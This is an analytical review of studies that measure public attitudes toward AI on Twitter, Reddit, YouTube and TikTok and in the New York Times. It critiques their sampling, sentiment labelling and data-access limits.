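Manikonda and Kambhampati measured tone with LIWC, the word-counting program that Savela and colleagues later used on Reddit. They report that experts and general tweeters were both positive overall, and that the experts were more negative. The experts scored higher on negative wording (0.60 against 0.25), but also on positive wording (3.25 against 0.82). Their ratio of positive to negative wording was about 5 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the general tweeters, so by that measure the experts were more positive. The general tweeters may have used fewer emotional words of both kinds because people often use hashtags to share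 a headline and a link, and headlines contain few such words.

Among general tweeters, 37% of AI tweets were about the effects of automation on the future and used words such as "jobs" and "revolution". The experts' largest topic, at 25%, was how to build AI systems.

Manikonda and Kambhampati also compared how far the two groups' tweets spread. Experts' tweets averaged 3.28 retweets and general tweeters' averaged 1.5, which they took as a sign that experts have greater reach. But the median was zero in both groups, so a minority of tweets produced the averages. The paper also reports that about 70% of each group's tweets had at least one retweet, which is impossible if the median is zero.

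An earlier version, which Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) also called *Tweeting AI*, reached the opposite conclusion. Its experts were 30 "AI influencers" from an IBM list that included Elon Musk. Only 35% of their tweets were retweeted, compared with 63% for the general tweeters, but they averaged twice as many retweets per tweet (39.6 against 19.4) because a few of their tweets were retweeted very heavily. Both versions appear to use the same collection of general tweets. The later version gives its average as 1.5 retweets instead of 19.4 without explaining the change, and neither version settles whether experts or general tweeters have more reach.

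In *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution*, Abbonato (2024) studied about 90,000 tweets from six European countries between 2006 and 2019. The share of neutral tweets fell while the positive and negative shares both rose, which Abbonato interprets as growing polarisation. The roughly 25,000 users in the sample had reacted to newspapers' tweets about technology or were connected to someone who had. The keywords also covered much more than AI and robots, and almost half of the British and German tweets mentioned blockchain. If cryptocurrency enthusiasts joined Twitter in large numbers during the 2010s, they could have produced much of the trend without anyone becoming more opinionated about AI.

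### Illustrators, writers and data scientists

Miyazaki and colleagues studied how people in different jobs reacted to generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code. They analysed 3.07 million English tweets that named a tool such as ChatGPT, Midjourney or GitHub Copilot, posted by 1.08 million users between January 2019 and March 2023. They identified users' jobs by searching their profiles for the 30 most common job titles.

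They also tried to remove automated accounts, but had the resources to check only those with more than five tweets in the collection. They classified about one in ten of these, 13,315 accounts, as bots. These accounts had posted 872,893 tweets, more than a sixth of the tweets the researchers had originally retrieved.

A language model then gave each tweet a sentiment score from -1 to 1. Miyazaki and colleagues averaged the scores for each person before averaging across an occupation, so the most frequent posters didn't dominate. They also scored a random sample of tweets by people in the same occupations. This check matters because people in some professions write more negatively than others on any topic. Lawyers, for instance, had relatively low scores in general but were among the most positive about generative AI.

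People in most occupations were more positive in tweets about these tools than in their ordinary tweets, and data scientists and product managers were among the most enthusiastic. Illustrators were by far the most negative, and artists, streamers and writers also scored low.

Fear of losing work does not readily explain the hostility, because the occupations whose tasks overlap most with AI were not the most hostile. Miyazaki and colleagues compared each occupation's tone with a published score for its exposure to AI and found that more exposed occupations were more positive (a correlation of 0.71). This result is fragile. The reported p-values imply that the comparison covered only 16 occupations, and without illustrators the correlation falls to 0.47 and is no longer statistically significant. With a second exposure score, the correlation was only 0.26. Still, neither score suggests that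 exposure makes people hostile.

This makes more sense given that the scores measure how closely AI relates to a job, not whether it helps or replaces the worker. A data scientist can use the new tools and perhaps build them, while an illustrator faces tools that companies trained on illustrators' pictures, usually without asking. Negative tweets from illustrators and artists were mainly about this training, and one accused Stable Diffusion's makers of "art theft". Someone could object to how companies built the tools in this way and still admire the results.

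Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe the reaction to a Twitter user who announced on 10 December 2022 that they had made a children's book in a weekend with ChatGPT and Midjourney. Writers, editors and art directors were among those who responded angrily. Some replies complained of stolen art, and others said children deserved better books. One animator wrote that their sister had recently earned only about $3,000 for 70 illustrations and a cover, and asked what AI would do to people who were already so badly paid. The writers' and artists' hostility thus concerned consent, quality and pay, and the tone of a tweet can't show which mattered most.

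### The first two months of ChatGPT

Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail, using 3,793,601 tweets about ChatGPT that 1,606,270 users posted between its launch and 1 February 2023. They labeled 51.0% of the tweets neutral and 30.6% positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Their stance labels mostly matched a human reader's.

They wanted to know whether users' occupations and countries predicted their opinions of ChatGPT and how soon they started tweeting about it. They used a language model to infer both from profiles, and it found an occupation for 31% of users and a country for 45%. The main analysis includes only users with both, about 313,000 people, or one user in five. People who state their job and location on Twitter are probably more likely to use it professionally than those who don't.

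The location field can also be misleading. The researchers selected 500 profiles to check the country labels, but could still open only 392 by early 2025. After reading these profiles in full, they found 83% of the labels reasonable.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues estimated people's skills from their occupations, using scores from O*NET, an American database of jobs, for the writing, programming and mathematics that each occupation requires. Every graphic designer in the data therefore has the same writing score, however much they write.

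The results, converted from the researchers' logarithmic estimates, were as follows:

| One extra point of skill required | Odds of a positive rather than neutral tweet | Odds of a negative rather than neutral tweet | Rate of joining the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10% lower | no clear difference | 3% lower |
| Mathematics | 9% higher | 6% lower | no clear difference |
| Programming | no clear difference | no clear difference | 10% higher |

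These effects are small. If 30.6% of tweets are positive at one level of writing skill, about 28% would be positive one point higher. A full point is a large step, since the standard deviation among users is 0.6. Occupations differed by considerably more than the three skills can explain, so knowing a user's occupation is more informative than knowing how much writing it involves.

To study culture, the researchers used country scores from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. People in countries that score high on individualism joined the discussion earlier and were more negative about ChatGPT. People in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity) were slightly less positive. The individualism finding contradicts an American survey in which more individualistic people had more favourable views of AI. But a country's score describes its whole population,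 and the people who tweeted about ChatGPT in its first two months were hardly typical of that population.

### Different people or changed minds?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more critical because sceptics joined it, and that the early users did not change their minds. This is a composition effect, a change in the average caused by a change in who is tweeting.

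The share of positive tweets about a chatbot can fall without anyone changing their view, because the mix of people tweeting can change. Suppose that only programmers and writers tweet about it, and that 40% of programmers' tweets and 20% of writers' tweets are positive. In the first week, programmers post 80% of the tweets, so the overall positive share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%. Later, more writers join in and programmers post only 40% of the tweets, so the positive share falls to 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%.

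A real change of mind could produce exactly the same fall:

| | Mix of tweets (programmers/writers) | Programmers positive | Writers positive | Overall positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80/20 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Later, if only the mix changes | 40/60 | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Later, if only programmers change their minds | 80/20 | 30% | 20% | 28% |

A researcher who has only the last column can't tell these two explanations apart. Separate figures for each occupation help, but the mix of people tweeting can also change within an occupation. For example, the most enthusiastic programmers may have tweeted in the first few days and the doubtful ones in January. The best way to rule this out is to follow the same individuals over time.

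Rauchfleisch and colleagues did not do this. Their evidence is that users who joined later were less positive on average. On a scale from -1 to 1, a user's average stance was about 0.001 lower for each day between the launch and their first tweet, or roughly 0.06 lower for someone who joined after two months than for someone who joined on the first day. This fits their explanation. But someone who first tweeted in late January wrote all of their tweets after weeks of news about cheating in schools and threatened jobs. Late joiners would have lower averages even if the early users had also soured on ChatGPT by then, because the early users' averages include their first excited tweets.

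The idea that writers gradually replaced programmers also explains less than the researchers suggest. Later joiners were less positive even after the analysis adjusted for occupational skills and country scores, so a shift toward jobs with more writing cannot account for that difference. Programming skill predicted early joining but not a positive stance. People in individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative, so the arrival of people from other countries should have made the discussion slightly more positive.

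The later joiners may still have been more sceptical in ways that their profiles don't reveal. The average user posted only 2.4 tweets about ChatGPT in the two months, so many had little opportunity to change their minds in public, and new arrivals could easily change the average attitude. To test this, the researchers could compare each person's December and January tweets, using only people who tweeted in both months. Even a small fraction of the 1.6 million users would be a large enough sample.

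Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to such a test. They collected the past tweets of 3,000 users, 100 from each occupation, and compared those tagged #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in the 60 days before and the 60 days after each user's first tweet about a generative AI tool. More of the users tweeted about AI afterwards, but the overall tone did not change. This is some evidence against a widespread change of mind, although it concerns the tone of tweets about AI in general, not the stance toward ChatGPT. Each daily average also includes only the users who tweeted that day, so the group still varies from day to day.

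Three of the 30 occupations showed a significant jump in tone, where about one or two would be expected by chance. Oddly, the largest jump was among illustrators. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that illustrators were impressed at first and grew angry later, when the copyright problem became clear. Given the number of comparisons, chance is at least as good an explanation.

Average sentiment can also change when the subject of the tweets changes. In a random sample of tweets with AI hashtags, sentiment rose in early 2023 because people promoting cryptocurrencies had started using the hashtags to attract attention, so the rise is not good evidence that people welcomed ChatGPT. When Miyazaki and colleagues divided the tweets by topic, only those about cryptocurrency had become sharply more positive. After ChatGPT's launch, "memecoins" and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange) were among the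 most distinctive words in these tweets.

### Fourteen languages

Miyazaki and colleagues studied only English tweets. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, extended the comparison to 14 languages, with 6.9 million tweets from June 2020 to May 2023. They used a different sentiment model for each language because no single program worked well in all of them. For each language, they compared the tweets about AI tools with 50,000 random tweets from 2022.

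The table gives average scores, from -1 to 1, for six of the languages.

| Language | Chat tools | Image tools | Ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.175 | 0.334 | 0.116 |
| French | 0.130 | 0.280 | 0.051 |
| Japanese | 0.064 | 0.149 | 0.263 |
| Portuguese | -0.297 | -0.143 | -0.174 |
| Italian | -0.599 | 0.206 | -0.047 |
| Dutch | 0.117 | 0.771 | 0.531 |

The last column is essential for comparing languages because the Dutch model gives ordinary tweets a high score. Dutch tweets about chatbots fall well below that score, while Portuguese tweets about chatbots are only a little more negative than other Portuguese tweets. The first column alone makes Dutch speakers seem much fonder of chatbots than Portuguese speakers.

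Tweets about chat tools were more positive than ordinary tweets in English and French, but more negative in the other 12 languages. The positive results of English-language studies are therefore a poor guide to what people wrote in other languages. The comparison is also limited because ordinary tweets cover many subjects, such as football and birthdays, and people may write about software in a different tone whatever they think of it.

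Tweets about image tools scored much higher, above ordinary tweets in 11 of the 14 languages. Murayama and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that image tools came out earlier and attracted fewer tweets, probably from enthusiasts, while ChatGPT also drew in people who worried about their jobs. The second is that people mostly make pictures for fun but use chatbots for work. Words such as "destroy" and "dangerous" stood out in negative tweets about chat tools, which could fit either explanation. Comparing what the same users wrote about both kinds of tool would help decide between the two explanations.

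The study also links a drop in sentiment in several languages on 29 March 2023 to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The ban was a common topic in most of the languages and may have prolonged the drop, but it did not start it, because Italy's data protection authority issued its order on 30 March. An open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems was making headlines on the 29th.

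### Health AI in 2023

The 2023 posts about AI and health that Wass and colleagues analysed were more favourable than the tweets about ChatGPT. Of the 386,287 posts in their regional comparison, 65% were positive toward AI, 25% neutral and 9% negative.

When Wass and colleagues read a sample of the tweets, they found many from companies, news outlets, universities, health organisations and technology influencers rather than from members of the public giving an opinion. They also cite estimates that 9% to 15% of active accounts on the platform are automated. The largest topic was the technology industry, and it included direct marketing, which may help explain why a language model detected optimism in 98% of the posts on that topic.

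The kind of author may also explain some of the regional differences. Posts from the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean region, which came mainly from the United Arab Emirates, were the most positive (74%) and the most likely to be about the technology industry (27%). The Western Pacific had the lowest positive share (60%). Its posts were hardly more negative than average, but more of them were neutral. It also had the largest share of posts about research events such as conferences, and a conference announcement contains no opinion for or against AI. The regional figures exclude the 40% of posts whose users did not disclose a location, and the Eastern Mediterranean supplied fewer than 2% of posts.

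Wass and colleagues describe privacy as the most prominent concern. Of the posts that addressed privacy, 33% indicated that health AI threatened it, the highest share of critical posts for any quality they examined. The share was 19% for trustworthiness and 8% for usefulness.

People disagreed most about privacy, but many more posts dealt with trustworthiness and usefulness. About 31,000 posts called health AI untrustworthy, 24,000 questioned its usefulness and 23,000 saw a threat to privacy.

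### How Twitter's prices thinned the record

Most of these studies relied on Twitter's application programming interface (API), a service that lets a researcher's software request tweets directly. Researchers used Twitter heavily because it was open and cheap. *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reports that more than 17,500 academic papers had used the platform's data since 2020.

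In February 2023, Twitter announced the end of free access. Computing's *Twitter confirms* quotes an email saying that a "basic" plan at $100 a month would replace the academic programme. That plan allowed 10,000 tweets a month, and Nieman Lab reports that larger plans started at $42,000 a month. In an open letter quoted in ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter's data paywall as 'outrageously expensive'*, researchers said that 10,000 tweets was 0.3% of what they could previously collect in a day.

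By 2025, the price had changed again, to $5,000 a month for a million tweets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). At that price, collecting the 3.79 million tweets about ChatGPT would take four months and cost $20,000. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes a cheaper plan, $200 a month for 15,000 tweets, under which the same collection would take 21 years. Free access ended for that study while data collection was still under way.

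Twitter restricted researchers' access just as public discussion of AI was growing fastest. The tweets collected by Rauchfleisch and colleagues end on 1 February 2023, those collected by Miyazaki and colleagues on 26 March, and those collected by Murayama and colleagues on 2 May. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported at the end of May that the company had started to cut researchers off. Some later papers therefore describe an earlier period than their dates suggest. Rauchfleisch and colleagues' 2025 paper covers the winter of 2022–23, and Wass and colleagues' 2026 paper covers 2023.

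Wass and colleagues bought their posts from Meltwater, a commercial data company, under a contract that prevents them from sharing the data. Anyone checking their labels has to buy the posts again, and by then some users will have deleted theirs. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing collections, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*. Other platforms have become harder to study too. Reddit restricted free access to its data soon after Twitter did, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025).

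Buying new tweets would not be enough to restore the series, because the people who use X have changed since Musk's takeover. A researcher who found a fresh sample more hostile to AI than the tweets of early 2023 would face the same problem as Rauchfleisch and colleagues, and the original users would be harder to track after a gap of several years.

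## AI on Reddit, YouTube and TikTok since 2022

Researchers could still study discussion of AI on Reddit after the spring of 2023 because public archives keep copies of its posts. Two teams used these archives to cover most of the period since ChatGPT's launch, and a third collected videos from YouTube and TikTok. The first team found slightly more trust than distrust, the second found almost twice as many negative posts as positive ones, and the third found three times as many videos embracing AI as resisting it. Much of the difference comes from what each team chose to count.

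### A narrow lead for trust

Pessianzadeh and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label trust and distrust in posts from 39 subreddits (Reddit forums), dated November 2022 to June 2025. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on generative AI with positive expectations, and distrust as active suspicion of it. The model labelled 31% of the posts as trusting, 26% as distrusting and 41% as neither. In most months, 30% to 35% of posts showed trust and 20% to 30% showed distrust. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 2, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference late that year.

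The model's labelling errors probably don't explain why it found more trust than distrust. On the test posts, it mistook trust for distrust eight times and distrust for trust once. More often, it found trust or distrust in posts that people had labelled as neither, which happened with more than a third of those posts. A rough correction based on these errors gives about 20% trust, 15% distrust and 58% neither. The correction may still understate the model's errors, because the full collection is probably harder to classify than the test posts. The researchers wanted plenty of clear examples, so they had two other language models screen the posts before people labelled them.

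Personal experience was by far the most common reason for both trust and distrust of AI. Among posts that expressed trust, 95% mentioned or implied that AI was competent, while 88% of those that expressed distrust called it unreliable and only 16% suggested that it was malevolent. In Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, an August 2026 account of the study, Pessianzadeh sums up the posters' questions as "Does it work? Is it accurate? Can I rely on it?"

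The researchers warn that ethical concerns may be more common than they appear in the posts, because people on social media tend to write about immediate experiences rather than broader worries. The models were also worst at recognising abstract judgments, such as whether a company was open about its data.

The choice of forums and keywords skewed the sample in the same direction. The subreddit r/ChatGPT alone supplied 47% of the posts, and the keyword list named many chatbots but not the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Only 3,012 of the 162,138 posts in the Stable Diffusion forum remained. Illustrators, who were the most hostile group in Miyazaki and colleagues' Twitter data, objected mainly to image tools. The general forum r/technology contributed 13 posts out of 128,322, probably because most posts there link to news stories and the researchers excluded posts without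 their own text.

GPT-5.1 also inferred what kind of person had written each post. Business leaders, academics and software developers expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the "general public" expressed more distrust. The paper is inconsistent about journalists, who lean toward distrust in its results and toward trust in its discussion. "General public" is a label GPT-5.1 gave to some Reddit posts. Someone who describes using ChatGPT is likely to be labelled a "generative AI user" instead, so the "general public" may mostly be people who write about AI without describing their own use of it.

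### How each new model changed the mood

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 subreddits, nearly all devoted to particular chatbots or their makers. A language model identified the products named in each post and, if there was only one, labelled the writer's stance toward it. Of these single-product posts, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

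The weekly shares moved in different directions for the three companies that people discussed most:

| Company | Period | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | late 2022 to late 2025 | little change | from 27% to 46% |
| Google | early 2023 to late 2025 | little change | up about 15 points |
| Anthropic | late 2023 to late 2025 | from 20% to 35% | from 49% to 27% |

Anthropic's positive share first overtook its negative share in the week of 20 October 2025 and stayed ahead through December. The figures in the table slightly exaggerate the change because weekly shares fluctuate. On a trend line that is less sensitive to spikes, the positive share rose by 12 points and the negative share fell by 14.

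These results look much more negative than those of Pessianzadeh and colleagues, although r/ChatGPT is the largest source in both studies. The later end date explains some of the extra negativity, but not the gap between 31% trust in one study and 20% positive posts in the other, since OpenAI's positive share hardly changed in three years. The labelling instructions probably matter more. Rahimzadeh and colleagues told their model to label a post neutral unless the writer explicitly praised or criticised the product, even if the writer described using it for a task. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked their annotators whether a post expressed "any level" of trust or distrust, so a post by someone who relies on ChatGPT for homework without praising it could easily count as trust.

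Rahimzadeh and colleagues then compared sentiment before and after each of 35 model releases, with a window of 46 days on either side for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. Sentiment shifted significantly around 17 of the releases. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Release | Positive | Negative | Common subject afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | -3.5 | +10.3 | the loss of the older GPT-4o |
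| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | +3.1 | -4.3 | narrower complaints than after GPT-5 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | +5.3 | -10.5 | the programming tool Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | -0.5 | +6.4 | a drop in quality |
| DeepSeek R1 | -8.1 | +16.0 | errors, outages and failed access |

Few of these shifts reflect only what people thought of a new model. Much of the anger after Claude 4.1 concerned a fault that Anthropic acknowledged in late August 2025. The 55 days after Claude 4.1 are also the 55 days before Claude 4.5, so that period is the baseline for Claude 4.5. Some of the 7.7-point fall in negative posts after Claude 4.5 may therefore just be recovery from the fault. The shift after DeepSeek R1 also partly reflects a change in who was posting. Posts about DeepSeek rose from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days after, so most of the people complaining had probably never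 posted about it before.

The researchers also found that posts in the forums dedicated to Claude were more negative about Anthropic (37%) than posts elsewhere (29%). Anthropic's good results therefore can't be explained simply by fans in r/ClaudeAI, where 86% of the posts about it appeared. But programmers may still have joined r/ClaudeAI in large numbers after Claude Code became widely available, and the comparison doesn't break the results down by date.

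### Disliking a product and opposing AI

Negative posts about a chatbot often come from people who want more of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, some users complained that they had lost a companion, and others that the change had disrupted how they wrote or programmed. These users opposed GPT-5 because they strongly preferred GPT-4o. Pessianzadeh and colleagues' examples of distrust include a post saying that "GPT4 is working really badly all of a sudden", which suggests that the poster used it regularly.

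Rising negativity about ChatGPT is therefore compatible with both growing reliance on it and growing hostility to AI, and these data can't distinguish between them. Approval of a product is no better a guide to attitudes toward AI, because a programmer who is delighted with Claude Code may also expect it to take their job.

Researchers have to look in other forums to find people who object to AI itself. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 21 subreddits created to oppose, defend or debate AI. None of them is in either of the other two Reddit collections. The largest, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in the 15 months after its first post in March 2025. Across the 21 forums, monthly posts rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, excluding deleted posts and those with almost no text.

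Adding these forums to a keyword search would still miss many posts. In a sample from these communities, Zhang and colleagues' keyword filter kept fewer than a third of the posts. People can mock "slop" or "AI bros" without naming a product. Many posts also have little or no text to search. In r/FuckAI, only 516 of 5,444 posts remained after deleted, empty and very short posts were removed.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. They found toxicity in 30.0% of posts in the 21 forums, compared with 4.4% in four general AI forums, including r/ChatGPT. Toxicity is a poor measure of opposition to AI because much of the abuse was between AI's defenders and its opponents. In the forums that defend AI, 67% of the toxic posts attacked its opponents.

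The argument has grown, but the toxic share rose only from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and has stayed near that level since. In March 2025, when people used a new OpenAI image generator to imitate the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, posts in the 21 forums rose by 141%, but the toxic share barely changed.

### Three to one on YouTube and TikTok

The political scientist Andy Hall and his team collected about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos posted in 2026 for *Memes > Doom*, an article published that June in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. The videos had more than two billion views in total. The team transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper and used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to sort them by stance and topic, checking samples by hand to set the thresholds. They called the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" because, after watching many of the videos, they found "positive" and "negative"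 too crude.

Adopter content led by about three to one. The topic shares, weighted by views, were:

| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
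| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Hall's team concluded that people on these platforms talk about AI in more immediate and personal terms than politicians and AI companies do. The topic shares support this fairly well. Among adopters, job-hunting tips got far more attention than scientific discovery. Complaints about stolen art got nearly four times as much attention as complaints about data centres. Topics are also easier to identify than a creator's stance, since a video about getting out of debt with ChatGPT is plainly about personal finance.

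The three-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence. Hall's team found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI, so the ratio depends on the mix of keywords. Adding one popular hashtag for AI art could bring in thousands of positive videos. Searching for opinionated words is also likely to miss videos that mention AI only in passing.

The ratio of adopter to resister content depends even more on whether it includes memes. A clip of dancing pandas made with AI counts as adopter content because its creator used the tool, but it doesn't show whether the creator thinks AI is good for the world. If the ratio uses the same weighting as the topic shares, removing memes and effects cuts it from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. Also removing the creative tools category, which is mostly people showing off things they have made, leaves 1.3:1. Videos about careers, education and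 science, in which people more often recommend AI for something useful, roughly equal all the resister content.

Some of the resister content is doubtful too. The deepfake category contains many news reports, and one of its examples is a cybersecurity presenter's tip for exposing scammers on video calls, which someone who likes AI could also give. Removing this category would bring the ratio back up, which suggests that no single figure is very reliable.

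It is also unclear whether the ratio compares numbers of videos or numbers of views. The article describes adopter videos as outnumbering resister videos, but the team weighted every topic by views. The average video had about 80,000 views, and if a few had tens of millions each, they could account for much of a topic's share.

Hall's team write that the ratio "doesn't mean that sentiment towards AI in general is positive", and they accept that social media over-represents people who are constantly online. They still call the ratio a leading indicator, arguing that opinion about AI is not yet settled. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that people with negative views of AI outnumbered those with positive views in all five.

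### What views, likes and posts reward

The most important objection came from a reader who commented below the article that the team had scored the creators and not the audience. A video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about slop counts the same as one that viewers loved. The reader suggested that the ratio might measure "content production incentives, not public sentiment".

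YouTube pays channel owners according to how many people watch their videos and see the advertisements, which can be a strong incentive to post AI clips. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a man who makes AI clips about a kitten and its father, each in an hour or two. In his best month he earned $9,000, more than he could expect in a year from an entry-level job after graduating. People with that opportunity will make many clips whatever they think of AI, so a researcher who counts the clips will find a lot of adoption.

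On TikTok, people don't even have to choose a video. Its "For You" page plays one recommended clip after another, and viewers don't know what is coming. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *AI vs. Human Paintings?*, note that view counts there depend largely on the recommendation algorithm. They compared 207 slideshows of AI-generated paintings with 210 slideshows of paintings by people, which they collected in November 2023:

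| On average | AI paintings | Human paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per 100 views | 10 | 19 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Tone of comments, from -1 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

TikTok viewers liked the human paintings about twice as often as the AI ones but shared the AI ones almost three times as often. The researchers guess that people shared the AI pictures because the technology astonished them, but say that a share can be a good or a bad sign. Measuring preference by likes would therefore give the opposite result from measuring it by shares.

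The comment scores favour the human paintings, but the comments on the AI paintings that remained after filtering are a small and unusual group. The researchers removed comments from both sets if nobody had liked them, if they only tagged another user or if a program judged them to be machine-written. This discarded 89% of the comments on AI paintings and 53% of those on human ones.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that YouTube videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, and that videos about controversies such as AI art attracted a lot of comments. Ranking AI videos by views therefore favours entertainment, and ranking them by comments gives more weight to controversies.

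Reddit users, unlike those on YouTube and TikTok, gather in forums by subject. People visit r/ChatGPT to ask for help, show what they have made or find out whether others have the same problem. Those whose chatbot is working as usual have little reason to post, so complaints are probably over-represented. Reddit users also vote posts up or down, but neither Pessianzadeh and colleagues nor Rahimzadeh and colleagues weighted posts by votes, so a complaint endorsed by thousands counted the same as one that was ignored. Hall's team, by contrast, let the most-watched videos dominate.

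It would be better to score the comments under the 25,000 videos and follow individual creators over time. If viewers dislike AI content, a creator who switches to it should lose likes per view and attract more hostile comments, even while the platform keeps recommending the videos. Some creators already seem worried about such a reaction. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, reports that many were reconsidering their use of AI after the YouTuber Hank Green's use of it made headlines.

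## AI and robots in the news

A news archive contains what editors chose to print, so it doesn't measure what readers thought. It may still hint at later public opinion, because many people first hear about a new technology in the news.

### Attention, tone and framing

Attention, the share of an outlet's articles that deal with AI, is the easiest thing to measure in a news archive. Tone is harder to measure because an article's sentiment can differ from its stance on AI, as it can in tweets. For example, an article about software that detects cancer may use gloomy words because of the disease rather than any distrust of the software.

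News researchers also study framing. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses Entman's 1993 definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is right or what should happen next.

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays. One reporter writes about shorter waiting times, another about radiologists' jobs, and a third about who is to blame if the software misses a tumour. All three articles may be accurate and equally neutral in tone, and a sentiment program might score them alike, but their readers will come away with different concerns.

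Chuan and colleagues also separate episodic frames from thematic ones. An episodic article reports one case or event, such as a product launch. A thematic article discusses AI more broadly, for example by describing how it is changing an industry.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three crowd workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked any hopes and concerns it expressed, choosing from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and humans losing control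 of AI.

The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, at the start of a slump in the field known as an AI winter. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one in all three decades, and both kinds became more common after 2009.

These ratings come closer to measuring stance than most scores in this field, because the workers judged the outlook for AI and not the cheerfulness of the wording. However, Fast and Horvitz counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, so one mildly hopeful worker and two neutral ones were enough. Workers agreed 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, but they would agree about 56% to 63% of the time by chance if optimistic ratings were two or three times as common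 as pessimistic ones.

The hopes and concerns changed more than the overall mood. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became rarer. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education grew. Hopeful remarks about AI's effect on work became less common, while worries about that effect increased sharply. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s.

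That last trend rests on few texts. The workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years of articles, and Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked. One vote was right 81% of the time. Requiring two votes removed all the false alarms but also lost 41% of the genuine cases. They did not report the same check for loss of control, which is vaguer and perhaps easier to mark by mistake. The rise is probably real, since it is large, but the exact multiple is unreliable because there were so few articles from the 1980s.

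### From one newspaper to "public perception"

The study's title refers to public perception, and Fast and Horvitz use the *Times* as a proxy for it because no other corpus goes back so far. A long record is useful for following one newspaper through time, but it does not make the newspaper's reporters or readers typical of Americans.

In the examples Fast and Horvitz give, the fears are those of computer scientists and well-known public figures. One article, from 2009, describes a group of computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about AI. Fast and Horvitz note that coverage increased sharply after a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, and the 2009 example seems to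 be about the same event. An increase in such articles shows that prominent people were voicing the fear and that editors found it newsworthy, but not whether readers shared it.

Fast and Horvitz looked for outside evidence of the same trend on Reddit. They trained a classifier on the labelled newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The share of posts about losing control rose much as it had in the newspaper. In a hand-checked sample of 100 posts, the classifier had a precision of 0.8.

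This is some evidence that the worry was spreading beyond the newsroom, but it covers only one of the fifteen hopes and concerns, and only five of the thirty years. Redditors also share and discuss news articles, so the two records are not independent. People who post about artificial intelligence on Reddit are another self-selected group.

### Is the coverage biased against AI?

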